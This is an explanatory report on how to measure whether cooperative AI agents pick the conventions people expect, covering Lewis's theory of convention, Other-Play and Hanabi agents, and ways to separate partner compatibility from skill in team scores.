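# Measuring whether coordinating agents choose the conventions people expect

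## Conventions, expectations and the agents being compared

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. For example, driving on the left would work as well as driving on the right, but a driver keeps right because the other drivers do. Artificial agents that share a task with people face the same kind of choice. A robot and a pedestrian who meet in a narrow corridor can pass on either side, but only if their choices are compatible. To measure whether an agent picks the side people expect, a researcher has to define what counts as a convention and, less obviously, specify whose expectations count and whom they are about.

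### Coordination problems and conventions

Philosophers mostly start from Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which builds on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Convention for One* (2026), a paper in the same tradition, describes this account as arguably still the received view.

Lewis's account begins with coordination problems. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, meaning that neither diner could have done better by going elsewhere alone. Lewis defines a coordination equilibrium more strictly, as one in which no agent would have done better if any single agent, themselves or someone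 else, had acted differently. It is proper if each agent strictly prefers it to any other outcome they could have reached, given the others' choices. A coordination problem is a situation in which the agents' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two proper coordination equilibria.

The "at least two" matters because if only one outcome suited both diners, each could usually work it out from the payoffs. With two, even perfect knowledge of the game is not enough, and each diner needs a belief about what the other will do. How strong that belief must be depends on how bad a mismatch is. At the restaurants, anything better than even odds is enough. Lewis also gives a game in which the payoff is 3 for matching on option A, 1 for matching on option B, −26 for choosing A while the partner chooses B, and 0 for choosing B while the partner chooses A. If *p* is the probability that the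 partner chooses A, then A is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) and B is worth 1 − *p*, so A is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 0.9. An agent that guesses people's choices correctly four times in five would do well at the restaurants but badly in Lewis's game.

A convention, for Lewis, is a solution to a recurring problem of this sort. Take a regularity R in how the members of a group act whenever a certain situation comes up. R is a convention if and only if these five things hold, and it is common knowledge in the group that they hold:

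1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects the others to conform to R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants full conformity to R, given that all but at most one person conforms;
5. there is some rival regularity, impossible to follow together with R, that everyone would want in the same way if all but at most one person followed it instead.

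Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary in that people could have settled on different ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys objections to nearly every clause, and some of them matter more for machines than they did for people. Tyler Burge argued that participants in a convention need not know that any alternative exists, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation rather than in their beliefs. On that view, a trained program can follow a convention without representing an alternative to it, which seems right. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, so a solution that almost any group would reach is less conventional than one that a small accident could have reversed.

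Conventions also govern meaning. *Convention for One* adopts a signalling game from Lewis, in which a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver who cannot see the state then picks one of two acts. Both players score if the act fits the state. Either signal can stand for either state, as long as the sender and receiver pair them the same way.

### Three things "what people expect" can mean

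"The conventions people expect" may refer to the modal human choice, the option that the largest share of a stated group picks in a situation. A researcher finds this by watching people choose. The phrase may instead refer to what people think other people would do, which a researcher finds by collecting guesses about others. Or it may refer to what people think this particular machine will do, which a researcher finds by showing them the machine, or telling them about it, and asking.

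The modal human choice can differ from the choice people expect of others, as another of Lewis's examples shows. Two people are talking on the telephone when the line drops, and the call resumes only if one rings back while the other waits. Suppose, for illustration, that most people wait because they think the other person will ring. An agent that copies what most people do will also wait, and nobody calls. The conversation resumes if the agent instead does what people expect of a partner and rings back. Now suppose the same people believe that automated assistants never redial. They will ring back when their partner is an assistant, so an agent that has learned what people expect of each other will ring at the same time and get a busy signal.

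When both parties must do the same thing, behaviour and expectation are more closely related but still distinct. Lewis separates first-order expectations (I expect you to go to the station) from higher-order ones (I expect you to expect me to go there). People who cannot communicate often choose the option that stands out. They may be drawn to it themselves, or they may only expect others to be drawn to it. Lewis points out that if they choose it only because of that expectation, it would not matter whether anyone was actually drawn to it. Data on what people prefer when choosing alone can therefore fail to show what they choose when they have to match a partner.

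An agent is called predictable if people can tell what it will do next, and legible if they can tell what it is trying to do.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without consulting the other. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. When every lever has a payoff of 1.0 and nothing distinguishes the levers, the players can only pull at random, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Another version lowers one lever's payoff to 0.9 and leaves the other nine at 1.0.

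Swapping any two of the nine leaves the game exactly as it was. Such a swap is a symmetry of the game. A symmetry-invariant agent learns not to rely on arbitrary labels, so it treats options that differ only in label alike, and here it must give all nine levers the same probability. Write *q* for the probability that it pulls the 0.9 lever. Each of the others then gets (1 − *q*)/9, and with a partner who follows the same rule the expected payoff is

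0.9*q*² + 9 × ((1 − *q*)/9)² = 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

This comes to 1/9, or about 0.11, at *q* = 0, and 0.9 at *q* = 1. The curve is convex, so no value of *q* in between gives more than 0.9, and the agent always pulls the 0.9 lever. It gives up 0.1 points to avoid an 8/9 chance of scoring zero.

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, builds this reasoning into the objective. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π¹, π²) is the expected reward when one partner follows π¹ and the other π². Ordinary training looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

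E<sub>φ</sub>[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's known symmetries. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now meets a partner whose "fourth lever" may be any of the nine, and it averages 1/9. No relabelling ever moves the 0.9 lever, since no other lever pays the same.

A person facing real levers, by contrast, sees them in a row, so one comes first, and one may have a star painted on it. Hu and colleagues call such features action labels and deliberately set them aside. They note that people's focal points, the options people converge on without communicating because they stand out to all of them, typically depend on labels that a shared background makes meaningful. A person may reason that the first lever stands out, that their partner will notice this too, and that it yields the full 1.0. But the 0.9 lever also stands out, and Lewis observed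 that the salient option does not have to be good and could even be "uniquely bad".

The right lever therefore depends on which levers people pull. Let *f* be the share of people who pull the first lever and *r* the share who pull the 0.9 lever. An agent that meets a random person earns *f* on average from the first lever and 0.9*r* from the other, so it should pull the first whenever *f* is greater than 0.9*r*. The rules of the game don't determine *f* or *r*, so someone has to collect people's choices to estimate them.

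In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reverse the conflict with a variant in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever carries a "big red arrow". The payoffs and the label single out different levers, so a designer cannot build an agent that follows both.

Removing labels may also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe two players who must pick the same one of five cards. Ordinary training might produce one pair that always picks green and another that always picks purple. Other-Play prevents both habits but gives the players no other way to settle on a card. It can also leave more than one optimal policy. In a two-round game from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot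 Coordination* (2021), two agents choose between two levers, see what the other did, and choose again. If they matched by luck in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Both policies are optimal under Other-Play, but after a first-round match, an agent that repeats will always fail to match one that switches. People would presumably repeat. Lewis treats precedent as a source of salience in its own right; for example, two people who met somewhere yesterday tend to go back there today.

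### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself. During training, the agent controls both players and improves their policies together, and its self-play score is the reward the pair earns. Any arbitrary choice works because the copy makes the same one. In the lever game, for example, self-play can settle on any of the nine levers worth 1.0 and earn the full point. *Convention for One* gives a human parallel of a woman who often wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill. She tips the bottle over to tell her later self that she has, but a visitor would not know what the tipped bottle meant. Language models need no training on the task, so Hayler and colleagues use "self-play" for two instances of one model that receive the same prompt but different roles.

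Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. For two agents A and B in a two-player game the score is

½ [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ],

where the superscript marks the seat, so that each agent plays each role once. The separation can be slight, as when two runs of one method differ only in their random seed, or large, as when two companies built the models. Hu and colleagues regard cross-play as a cheap proxy for play with people, on the grounds that an agent unable to coordinate with another product of its own training method will hardly manage with a human. That inference runs in one direction only. Two agents that both pull the 0.9 lever have a fine cross-play score, and it is no help to either of them if people pull the first lever.

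Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule several teams of designers should all adopt if they must build agents for games they do not yet know and cannot consult one another about those games. The teams may share the rule but not the policies it produces. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent may study its partner while they interact. The formal zero-shot setting gives the partners no shared outside features and assumes that both were built for zero-shot coordination. People break both assumptions, because they bring a lifetime of shared labels and have not adopted a learning rule.

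### Hanabi

Many experiments on conventions use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and together they try to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. If a player plays a card that does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the top cards on the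 stacks, at most 25.

Hint tokens are scarce, so players use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose the red stack stands at 2, and a player can see no other red cards anywhere. Her partner tells her that one card in her hand is red. Eight red cards remain unseen (two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5), and only the 3s are playable, so taken literally, the hint leaves the card with a one in four chance of being playable. Yet she may well play it at once, reasoning that her partner would not have used a token on a card she should leave alone. Partners who share this convention understand the hint as a signal to play the card.

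Hu and colleagues found that their Other-Play agent tends to use colour hints partly to tell its partner to save a card, a habit they do not consider typical of seasoned players. Self-play can produce stranger conventions. In one of their examples, an agent names a colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run reads the same hint as "play your second card".

Serious human Hanabi players learn their conventions from others. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a community of players publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Their human records come from the platform where that community plays. What people expect in Hanabi therefore depends heavily on which group of people is considered.

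### The agents

SmartBot is a Hanabi program by O'Dwyer that follows hand-written rules, with no learning involved.

Other-Play agents learn by trial and error with randomly relabelled partners. In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the colours, which are interchangeable, but not the ranks, because each stack must be built in ascending order. Fukushima and Puphal describe Any-Play, a method by Lucas and Allen, as also modifying training to discourage conventions.

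In off-belief learning, an agent interprets earlier moves as if some fixed policy had chosen them, but assumes that future moves will follow the policy it is now learning. *The Convention Gap* (2026) explains that the fixed policy at level 1 picks legal moves at random, so a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content, and that the fixed policy at each later level is the policy from the level below. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) traces conventions to the order in which level 1 agents give hints, which depends on how likely the partner is to hold a playable card after the hint, judging by the literal information alone. The next level learns to exploit that order. Such conventions grow out of what hints literally reveal, unlike a code such as "hinting red means play the second card", which ignores it. The released agents go up to level 5, although the original paper gave no results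 for that level.

Behavioural cloning trains a program to imitate the choices in records of human play. Because sessions with people are expensive, researchers often use a clone as a human proxy, a test partner that stands in for people. A best response to a clone is a separate agent trained to earn as much as possible with the clone as its partner. In the lever game, if 40 per cent of people pull the first lever and 35 per cent pull the 0.9 lever, an accurate clone pulls each lever at those rates. The best response pulls the first lever every time, because that lever's expected payoff is 0.40, compared with 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 for the 0.9 lever.

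Language models play these games from a written description, without task-specific training. Hayler and colleagues distinguish text agents, which read the description and the history so far and return one action, from code agents, which read the description and write a policy for both players as a program. These models read the labels that Other-Play discards, and the choice of language can matter. For example, a rule that assigns signals in alphabetical order puts *cat* before *dog* in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

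## Why team score mixes compatibility with skill, and how to separate them

The obvious way to test an agent with people is to have them play together and measure their team score, the reward they earn together. This score matters in its own right because people want the task done, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about conventions. It rises when the agent chooses what its partner expects, but also when either player is good at the task or the cards are favorable.

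### What goes into a team score

Many experiments on human-agent teams use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks in a small kitchen carry ingredients to a pot, put the cooked soup in a dish and deliver it. Both earn points for each delivery. An agent that can reach everything in the kitchen can do all of this itself, so the team can score well even if the person contributes nothing. The agent then needs no convention except to keep out of the person's way. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), a group at Arizona State University tested leading Overcooked agents with learned models of people and with human participants, and measured how far the partners relied on each other's actions. They relied on each other very little, although earlier work had called these agents cooperative because their teams earned high rewards.

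Comparing the team with a person working alone does not separate compatibility from skill either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A gain over the unaided person may therefore come only from the AI's skill at the task.

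In the opposite case, the partners understand each other perfectly but the team still scores low because one agent plays badly. A Hanabi agent might interpret every hint as experienced players do but never keep track of the discard pile. If it throws away a red 4 without noticing that the other red 4 is already gone, the red stack can never get past 3, and the team loses two points.

Team score also depends on the skill of the human players. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, had 40 people play Overcooked with several agents, and they attribute the generally lower scores of human-agent teams to differences in participants' experience with the game. An agent that happens to be paired with the more experienced players will look better than it is. People also learn as they play. After a few games of Hanabi, someone may have worked out that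 their partner uses colour hints to mean "save this card", and from then on the score reflects how easily people can learn the agent's conventions, whether or not they expected them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses experiments in which an AI advised people, and finds tentative evidence of better results where people got feedback on outcomes. Researchers who want to know what people expect should therefore look at the first games separately.

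Team score also depends on luck. Some Hanabi shuffles put the 1s deep in the deck, and even excellent partners score badly. Dealing the same decks to every agent cancels much of this effect. The scoring rule can also distort the comparison. If a lost game counts as zero, an agent that loses one game in four and averages 20 in the rest ends up with 15, the same as a cautious agent that always scores 15.

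### Splitting the score into skill and fit

With scores for several agents, each paired with several kinds of partner, a researcher can write each average score as a sum:

J(i, j) = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>ij</sub>.

J(i, j) is the average score of agent i with partner j, and μ is the mean over all pairings. The agent effect a<sub>i</sub> is agent i's average score minus μ, and it measures the agent's general skill across partners. The partner effect b<sub>j</sub> is partner j's average score minus μ. The interaction c<sub>ij</sub> is what remains of J(i, j) after subtracting μ and both effects. It measures compatibility, which is how much better or worse the agent does with this kind of partner than expected from the skill of each. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) splits a table of agents and tasks in the same way, into each agent's average skill and each task's average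 difficulty.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each play Hanabi with a pool of AI partners and with a group of people.

| | With the AI pool | With people | Agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| Agent B | 16 | 13 | 14.5 |
| Partner's mean | 19 | 13.5 | 16.25 |

Agent A's mean is 1.75 above the overall mean, B's is 1.75 below it, and scores with people average 2.75 below it. If skill alone determined scores, A would score 16.25 + 1.75 − 2.75 = 15.25 with people. It scores 14, so its interaction with people is −1.25. B would score 16.25 − 1.75 − 2.75 = 11.75 but scores 13, an interaction of +1.25. B therefore fits people better, even though A scores higher with them.

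A is still the better choice for anyone who needs a Hanabi partner now. But B might well become the better choice if an engineer could improve its card counting without changing its conventions.

A leads B by 6 points with the AI pool and by 1 point with people. In a table with two rows and two columns, every interaction is a quarter of the difference between those leads, here 5/4 = 1.25, with a plus or minus sign. B's +1.25 with people therefore gives the same information as its −1.25 with the AI pool. The +1.25 could mean that B suits people, or only that B suits those AIs poorly.

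A different AI pool can reverse the result. Suppose the scores with people stay the same, but the new pool's habits resemble B's, so that A scores 18 with it and B scores 21. The overall mean is now 16.5, A's mean is 16 and B's is 17, so A's interaction with people becomes +1 and B's becomes −1. Adding agents also changes the interactions. If a third agent joins the original table and scores 10 with the AI pool and 12 with people, B's interaction with people drops from +1.25 to 0 and A's from −1.25 to −2.5. The gap between A and B stays at 2.5, so reporting differences between agents is safer than reporting one agent's interaction alone. It also helps to include several AI pools, trained by different methods, to check whether the sign holds.

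A positive interaction also doesn't have to come from a shared convention. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports scores for every pairing of 326 simple Hanabi agents. The agents averaged 8.20 with copies of themselves and 6.64 with the whole pool, but some of those that scored worst with copies did better with the pool. The paper attributes this to reckless agents that play bad cards whenever they have enough information to do so. They seem to do best with partners that seldom give hints, because they then lack the information to act. This counts as compatibility in the additive model, although it involves no agreement about what a hint means.

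The interaction also has to be larger than chance alone would produce. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each cell of the two-by-two table averages *n* independent games, the standard error of the interaction is 5/(2√*n*). With 16 games per cell it is 0.625, so an interaction of 1.25 is only two standard errors from zero. Games played by the same person are not independent, so they reduce the standard error less than the same number of games by different people would.

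*Peer Pressure* (2026) applies this test to a different kind of table, with results from contests between programs that attack code and programs that defend it. With 120 attempts per cell, the interactions varied six times as much as sampling error alone would produce, so skill did not explain the whole table. The paper also warns against the shortcut of counting pairs of rows that cross, where one program is ahead in one column and behind in another, because nearly all rows cross somewhere in noisy data. Random shuffling gave about 14 crossing pairs out of 15, and the real table gave no more.

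The last difficulty is the scale. A Hanabi score cannot exceed 25, but the additive prediction can. If the mean is 16, the agent effect +6 and the partner effect +5, the prediction is 27, and a perfect game counts as an interaction of −2. Points are also harder to gain near the top. Suppose agent C scores 24 with AIs and 20 with people, while agent D scores 20 and 15. C loses 4 points with people and D loses 5, so C appears to fit people better. But the ratio of points won to points missed falls from 24 to 4 for C, a sixfold drop, and from 4 to 1.5 for D, a drop of less than threefold, so on that scale D fits people better.

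The two scales agree for A and B. But A beats B with both kinds of partner, so stretching the scale could make the step from 13 to 14 count as much as the step from 16 to 22, and the interaction would disappear. If one agent scored higher with AIs and the other scored higher with people, no stretching could remove the interaction. Otherwise, the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

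### Other ways to take skill out, and what they cost

A researcher who lacks a full table of pairings might test each agent alone and subtract the solo scores from the team score. This requires a task that one player can do, and it assumes that solo skill carries over to teamwork. For language models, it seems to carry over badly. *ChatBench* compares answers to 396 test questions from two models alone, from people alone, and from people in conversation with a model. A model's solo accuracy failed to predict how accurate people were when they used it.

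Hanabi has no solo version, and the nearest substitute is self-play. Researchers often compare an agent's self-play score with its cross-play score, but a small gap can mean that the agent is equally poor at both. In one Overcooked kitchen, Kang and colleagues report 87 points in self-play and 83 in cross-play for a method called MEP, a gap of 4. Their own method scored 246 and 168, a gap of 78. MEP looks far more compatible if judged by the gap, but its agents scored about half as many points with unfamiliar partners.

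Dividing the cross-play score by the self-play score has the same problem. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this ratio to group similar agents. It sets the ratio to 1 when both scores are zero, since both agents have failed in the same way. That is sensible for grouping agents, but as a measure of compatibility it would give a perfect score to two cooks who never deliver a soup.

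#### Distance from the best achievable score

Another approach asks how much anybody could have earned with the same partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, call their version best-response proximity. For an agent π and a partner *k* it is

J(π, k) / J(BR(k), k),

where BR(k) is the best response to *k*. Wang and colleagues then average the middle half of the ratios across partners, so that a few extreme partners do not dominate. An agent that earns 40 points with a clumsy partner gets a ratio of 1 if 40 is all that anyone could earn with it. If the same agent earns 150 with a capable partner who could have helped it to 200, it gets 0.75. The raw scores would rank those two performances the other way round.

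Wang and colleagues build the test partners by adding bonuses and penalties for particular events in the game, which gives each partner its own habits. They train a best response to each partner alongside it. They select partners whose best responses differ, because two partners can act differently and still need the same behaviour from a teammate. They also include half-trained versions of the selected partners.

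Wang and colleagues then compared the resulting ranking of five training methods with a ranking from games with people, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in another. It was 0.90 and 0.60 for rankings made with human proxies, and 0.70 and 0.10 for rankings made with agents trained in self-play. These results are encouraging, but with five methods, a single swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The habits also come from events that a designer thought of, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not fully represent real partners.

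With human partners, the denominator of best-response proximity is hard to measure. Kang and colleagues trained most of their Overcooked agents for 30 million steps, far more than a volunteer would play. A researcher can instead train the best response against a human proxy, which brings in the proxy's mistakes, or use the highest average score that any tested agent earned with the same people. If that average is 20 points in the Hanabi example, A gets 14/20 = 0.70 and B gets 13/20 = 0.65. A stays ahead because both scores are divided by the same number. Best-response proximity removes differences between partners but not the effect of the agent's own skill, so a clumsy agent with perfect conventions still scores below 1.

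#### Tasks that one player cannot finish

A designer can also choose a task that neither agent can complete alone. In the Overcooked kitchen called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks so that neither can make and deliver a soup without the other. Kang and colleagues' plain self-play agents earned 200 points in this kitchen with copies of themselves, but 10 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a complete work area, nearly every method did well in cross-play.

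Their grid game in which four agents start in the middle and must reach four different goals isolates compatibility even better. Walking to a goal takes hardly any skill, but there are 24 ways to assign the goals. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar partners, and almost all of that loss comes from not agreeing on who goes where.

Forcing the players to depend on each other may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that both Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages failed to separate the training methods they tested, and that plain self-play did well in both. For Forced Coordination, this seems to directly contradict the 10 points above. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues used other self-play agents with rigid habits as partners, while Wang and colleagues used partners trained to have varied habits. Wang and colleagues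 attribute their result to the kitchens, which they say require too few cooperative strategies. The methods separated more clearly in kitchens where ingredients had to travel in both directions, and in kitchens with several recipes. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) credits a later version of the game, OvercookedV2, with making adaptation more necessary by hiding information from the cooks and adding chance events.

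In such tasks, one bad player can ruin the team's score. If either cook cannot use the pot, for example, the team scores zero whatever the other cook does, and the researcher learns nothing about their conventions.

#### Assigning each player to several teams

Economists face the same problem with human employees. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested whether some people make their teams perform better than the members' individual skills would predict. They first had 255 people work alone on tests of memory and pattern recognition, and on a task that involved finding the highest point of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned each person to up to four different groups of three, which did similar tasks together.

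For each task *k*, they predicted the score of group *g* from the sum of its members' solo scores X<sub>ik</sub>:

G<sub>gk</sub> = α<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ik</sub> + ε<sub>gk</sub>.

The residual ε<sub>gk</sub> is the amount by which the group beat or missed its prediction. Averaging it over the three tasks gives one figure per group, and averaging that figure over all of a person's groups estimates what the person adds. Each person needs to be in more than one group, because when a single group of three beats its prediction, any of the members could be responsible, or the three may just have got on well. If the same person moves to new groups and those also beat their predictions, that person is the likely reason.

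Weidmann and Deming found that a person one standard deviation higher on this index raised the group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations (*p* = 0.026). Without the solo tests, the figure would have been 0.24, so about half of what looked like a talent for teamwork was skill at the task. Estimates for individuals are noisy after only four groups. Among the 85 groups that did a fourth task, code-breaking, those with better team players scored higher, but the link was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.185).

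In the additive model, a team player in this sense has a high agent effect even after accounting for solo skill. The method averages over partners, so it cannot show that someone suits one kind of partner more than another. It is still the right way to collect data on human-agent teams. If each person plays with several agents in random order, and each agent plays with many people, the person's skill is no longer credited to the agent. The researcher then needs a second kind of partner to estimate compatibility.

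Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with an AI. They used answers from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. Their statistical method, item response theory, estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The two abilities were distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports the evidence for this as a difference of 50.9 in expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts unseen answers, with a standard error of 10.2. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with the AI but not alone.

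So matching participants on solo skill does not make them equal as partners. In this experiment, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. If one group of participants had been better collaborators than the other, that could easily explain the 6-point difference.

All this takes many sessions. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) found an easier way to measure human leadership. How well people led a team of AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect as leaders of human teams, which the researchers had estimated by repeated random assignment. That supports using AI followers to test human leaders, but not using AI partners to test whether another AI follows human conventions.

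### Weaker chess engines that make better partners

Chess is a rare case where researchers could measure both strength and fit in the same agents. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses Leela, a superhuman chess engine, and Maia, an engine trained to move like human players of a given level. The version of Maia in the study imitated players in about the 20th percentile on a popular chess site.

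In the tag-team game, a strong engine and a Maia play on the same side without being able to consult each other, and a coin flip before each move decides which of them plays it. A brilliant move is worth little if only a brilliant player could follow it up, because Maia makes the team's next move half the time.

Hamade and colleagues built three engines for this setting. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of positions and moves. Expector looks two moves ahead (one by each side), takes into account who might play them, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Attuned is a version of Leela with extra training on tag-team games. Each engine then teamed up with a Maia against Leela and another Maia. The table gives the percentage of points each engine's team scored, counting a draw as half a win, so 50 means an even match.

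| Engine | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Maia | 7.5 | 0.0 |

All three engines lose heavily to Leela on their own but beat it with a weak partner. Because the order reverses, a change of scale could not explain the difference. The bottom row shows that similarity is not enough without skill. A second Maia is as similar to its partner as an engine can be, but the pair gets only 7.5 per cent.

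Part of the advantage, however, comes from setting traps for the opposing team's weak Maia, not from helping the partner. When Hamade and colleagues limited Expector to setting traps, it still scored 62.5 per cent. A version that only tried to help its own partner scored 57 per cent. A purely cooperative game has no opponent to trick, so the 57 per cent figure is the better guide to how much such an engine could help there.

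The fit was also narrow. Expector kept a winning score (53 per cent) with a stronger Maia that it was not built for, but Tree fell to 41.5 per cent. Against teams with models of 23 individual players, versions of Expector built around a generic Maia had a median score of 53.3 per cent. With a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, a partner of similar strength but quite different style, Expector lost with 44 per cent, so it had evidently not learned to play well with weak players in general. Every partner was an engine, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to later work.

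### Why agreement among AIs is not agreement with people

Most studies of zero-shot coordination report cross-play between AIs that usually come from the same code and differ only in the random seed. Other-Play is meant to let agents from separate teams work together, but runs of a single program do not test that.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tried it for Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They made 22 implementations by varying, for example, the type of neural network, its starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each one eight times. They dropped eleven implementations that played too poorly with copies of themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

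This result supports the usual shortcut, but it covers only one game and one training method. One research team also wrote all the variants, so they probably differ less than agents written by people working independently would. Discarding the weaker half was reasonable because incompetent agents provide little evidence about coordination, but a real partner may be as weak as the discarded agents.

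The result cannot show that any of these agents would work well with a person. Wolski and colleagues tested them very carefully with AI partners, but the table of agents and partners still has no results for people. The agents all learned under a rule that ignores labels, and people did not. People who played Hanabi with an Other-Play agent, for instance, scored no better than with the hand-written SmartBot. In the lever game, agents that always pull the 0.9 lever agree perfectly with one another, whichever lever people pull.

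## Collecting human choices in one-shot coordination games

A researcher can estimate what share of people pull the first lever in the lever game, and what share pull the 0.9 lever, by having people play the game before any agent does. This method works for almost any situation with a definite set of options, although small changes in the instructions can change which option people choose most often.

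### Schelling's questions and the single round

The economist Thomas Schelling ran informal experiments of this kind for *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one, two people who could not communicate each named "heads" or "tails" and succeeded if their answers matched. Most people said heads. In another, they had to meet in New York City without having arranged a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

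Heads and tails have identical payoffs, so a theory that considers only payoffs predicts that two strangers will match half the time. People do better than that. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, explains that Schelling concluded from this that a theory of correct play should do at least as well as people manage without one. A symmetry-invariant agent falls short of that standard here because it has to treat the two words alike. It therefore matches a person half the time, whereas an agent that always says heads matches the majority.

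Each participant answers a question once and does not learn the partner's answer. Otherwise they could adapt, and their later answers would no longer show what they expected beforehand. Sugden describes how this kind of adaptation can turn a small chance difference into a convention. His model applies Lewis's dropped telephone call to pairs of people from a large population. At first nobody pays attention to who made the original call, and half of them ring back. Once people start to distinguish callers from receivers, chance will sooner or later make one group, say the callers, ring back slightly more often. People who notice this expect it to continue, so receivers start to wait, which gives callers more reason to ring. Eventually every caller rings and every receiver waits, though the opposite convention could just as well have developed.

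An observer who saw only the end of this process would learn nothing about what people expected at the start. Twenty rounds with feedback in a laboratory could obscure those expectations in the same way on a small scale, so a researcher who wants to measure prior expectations should withhold all results until the session ends.

### Picking freely and trying to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, gave two groups the same open questions, such as "Name any flower." One group could answer however they liked. They told the other group that each person had a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and that their objective was to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the leading answers to four of the questions, with percentages that fit groups of 88 and 90 people.

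| Question | Choosing freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 and 2000 6.8% each | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% |

Answers are far more concentrated when people try to match each other, and the most common answer changes for every question except the one about flowers. When asked for a number, 40 per cent of the people trying to match wrote 1, compared with 4.5 per cent of those choosing freely. An agent that gave the most common free choice, 7, would match about one in seven of the people trying to match.

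Geurts suggests that people who need to match look for a feature that both are bound to notice, though they may not have noticed it before they started looking. The number 1 is few people's favourite, but it stands out because counting starts there. The year 1990 was presumably the current year or close to it, and 1971 may have been a common birth year among the participants.

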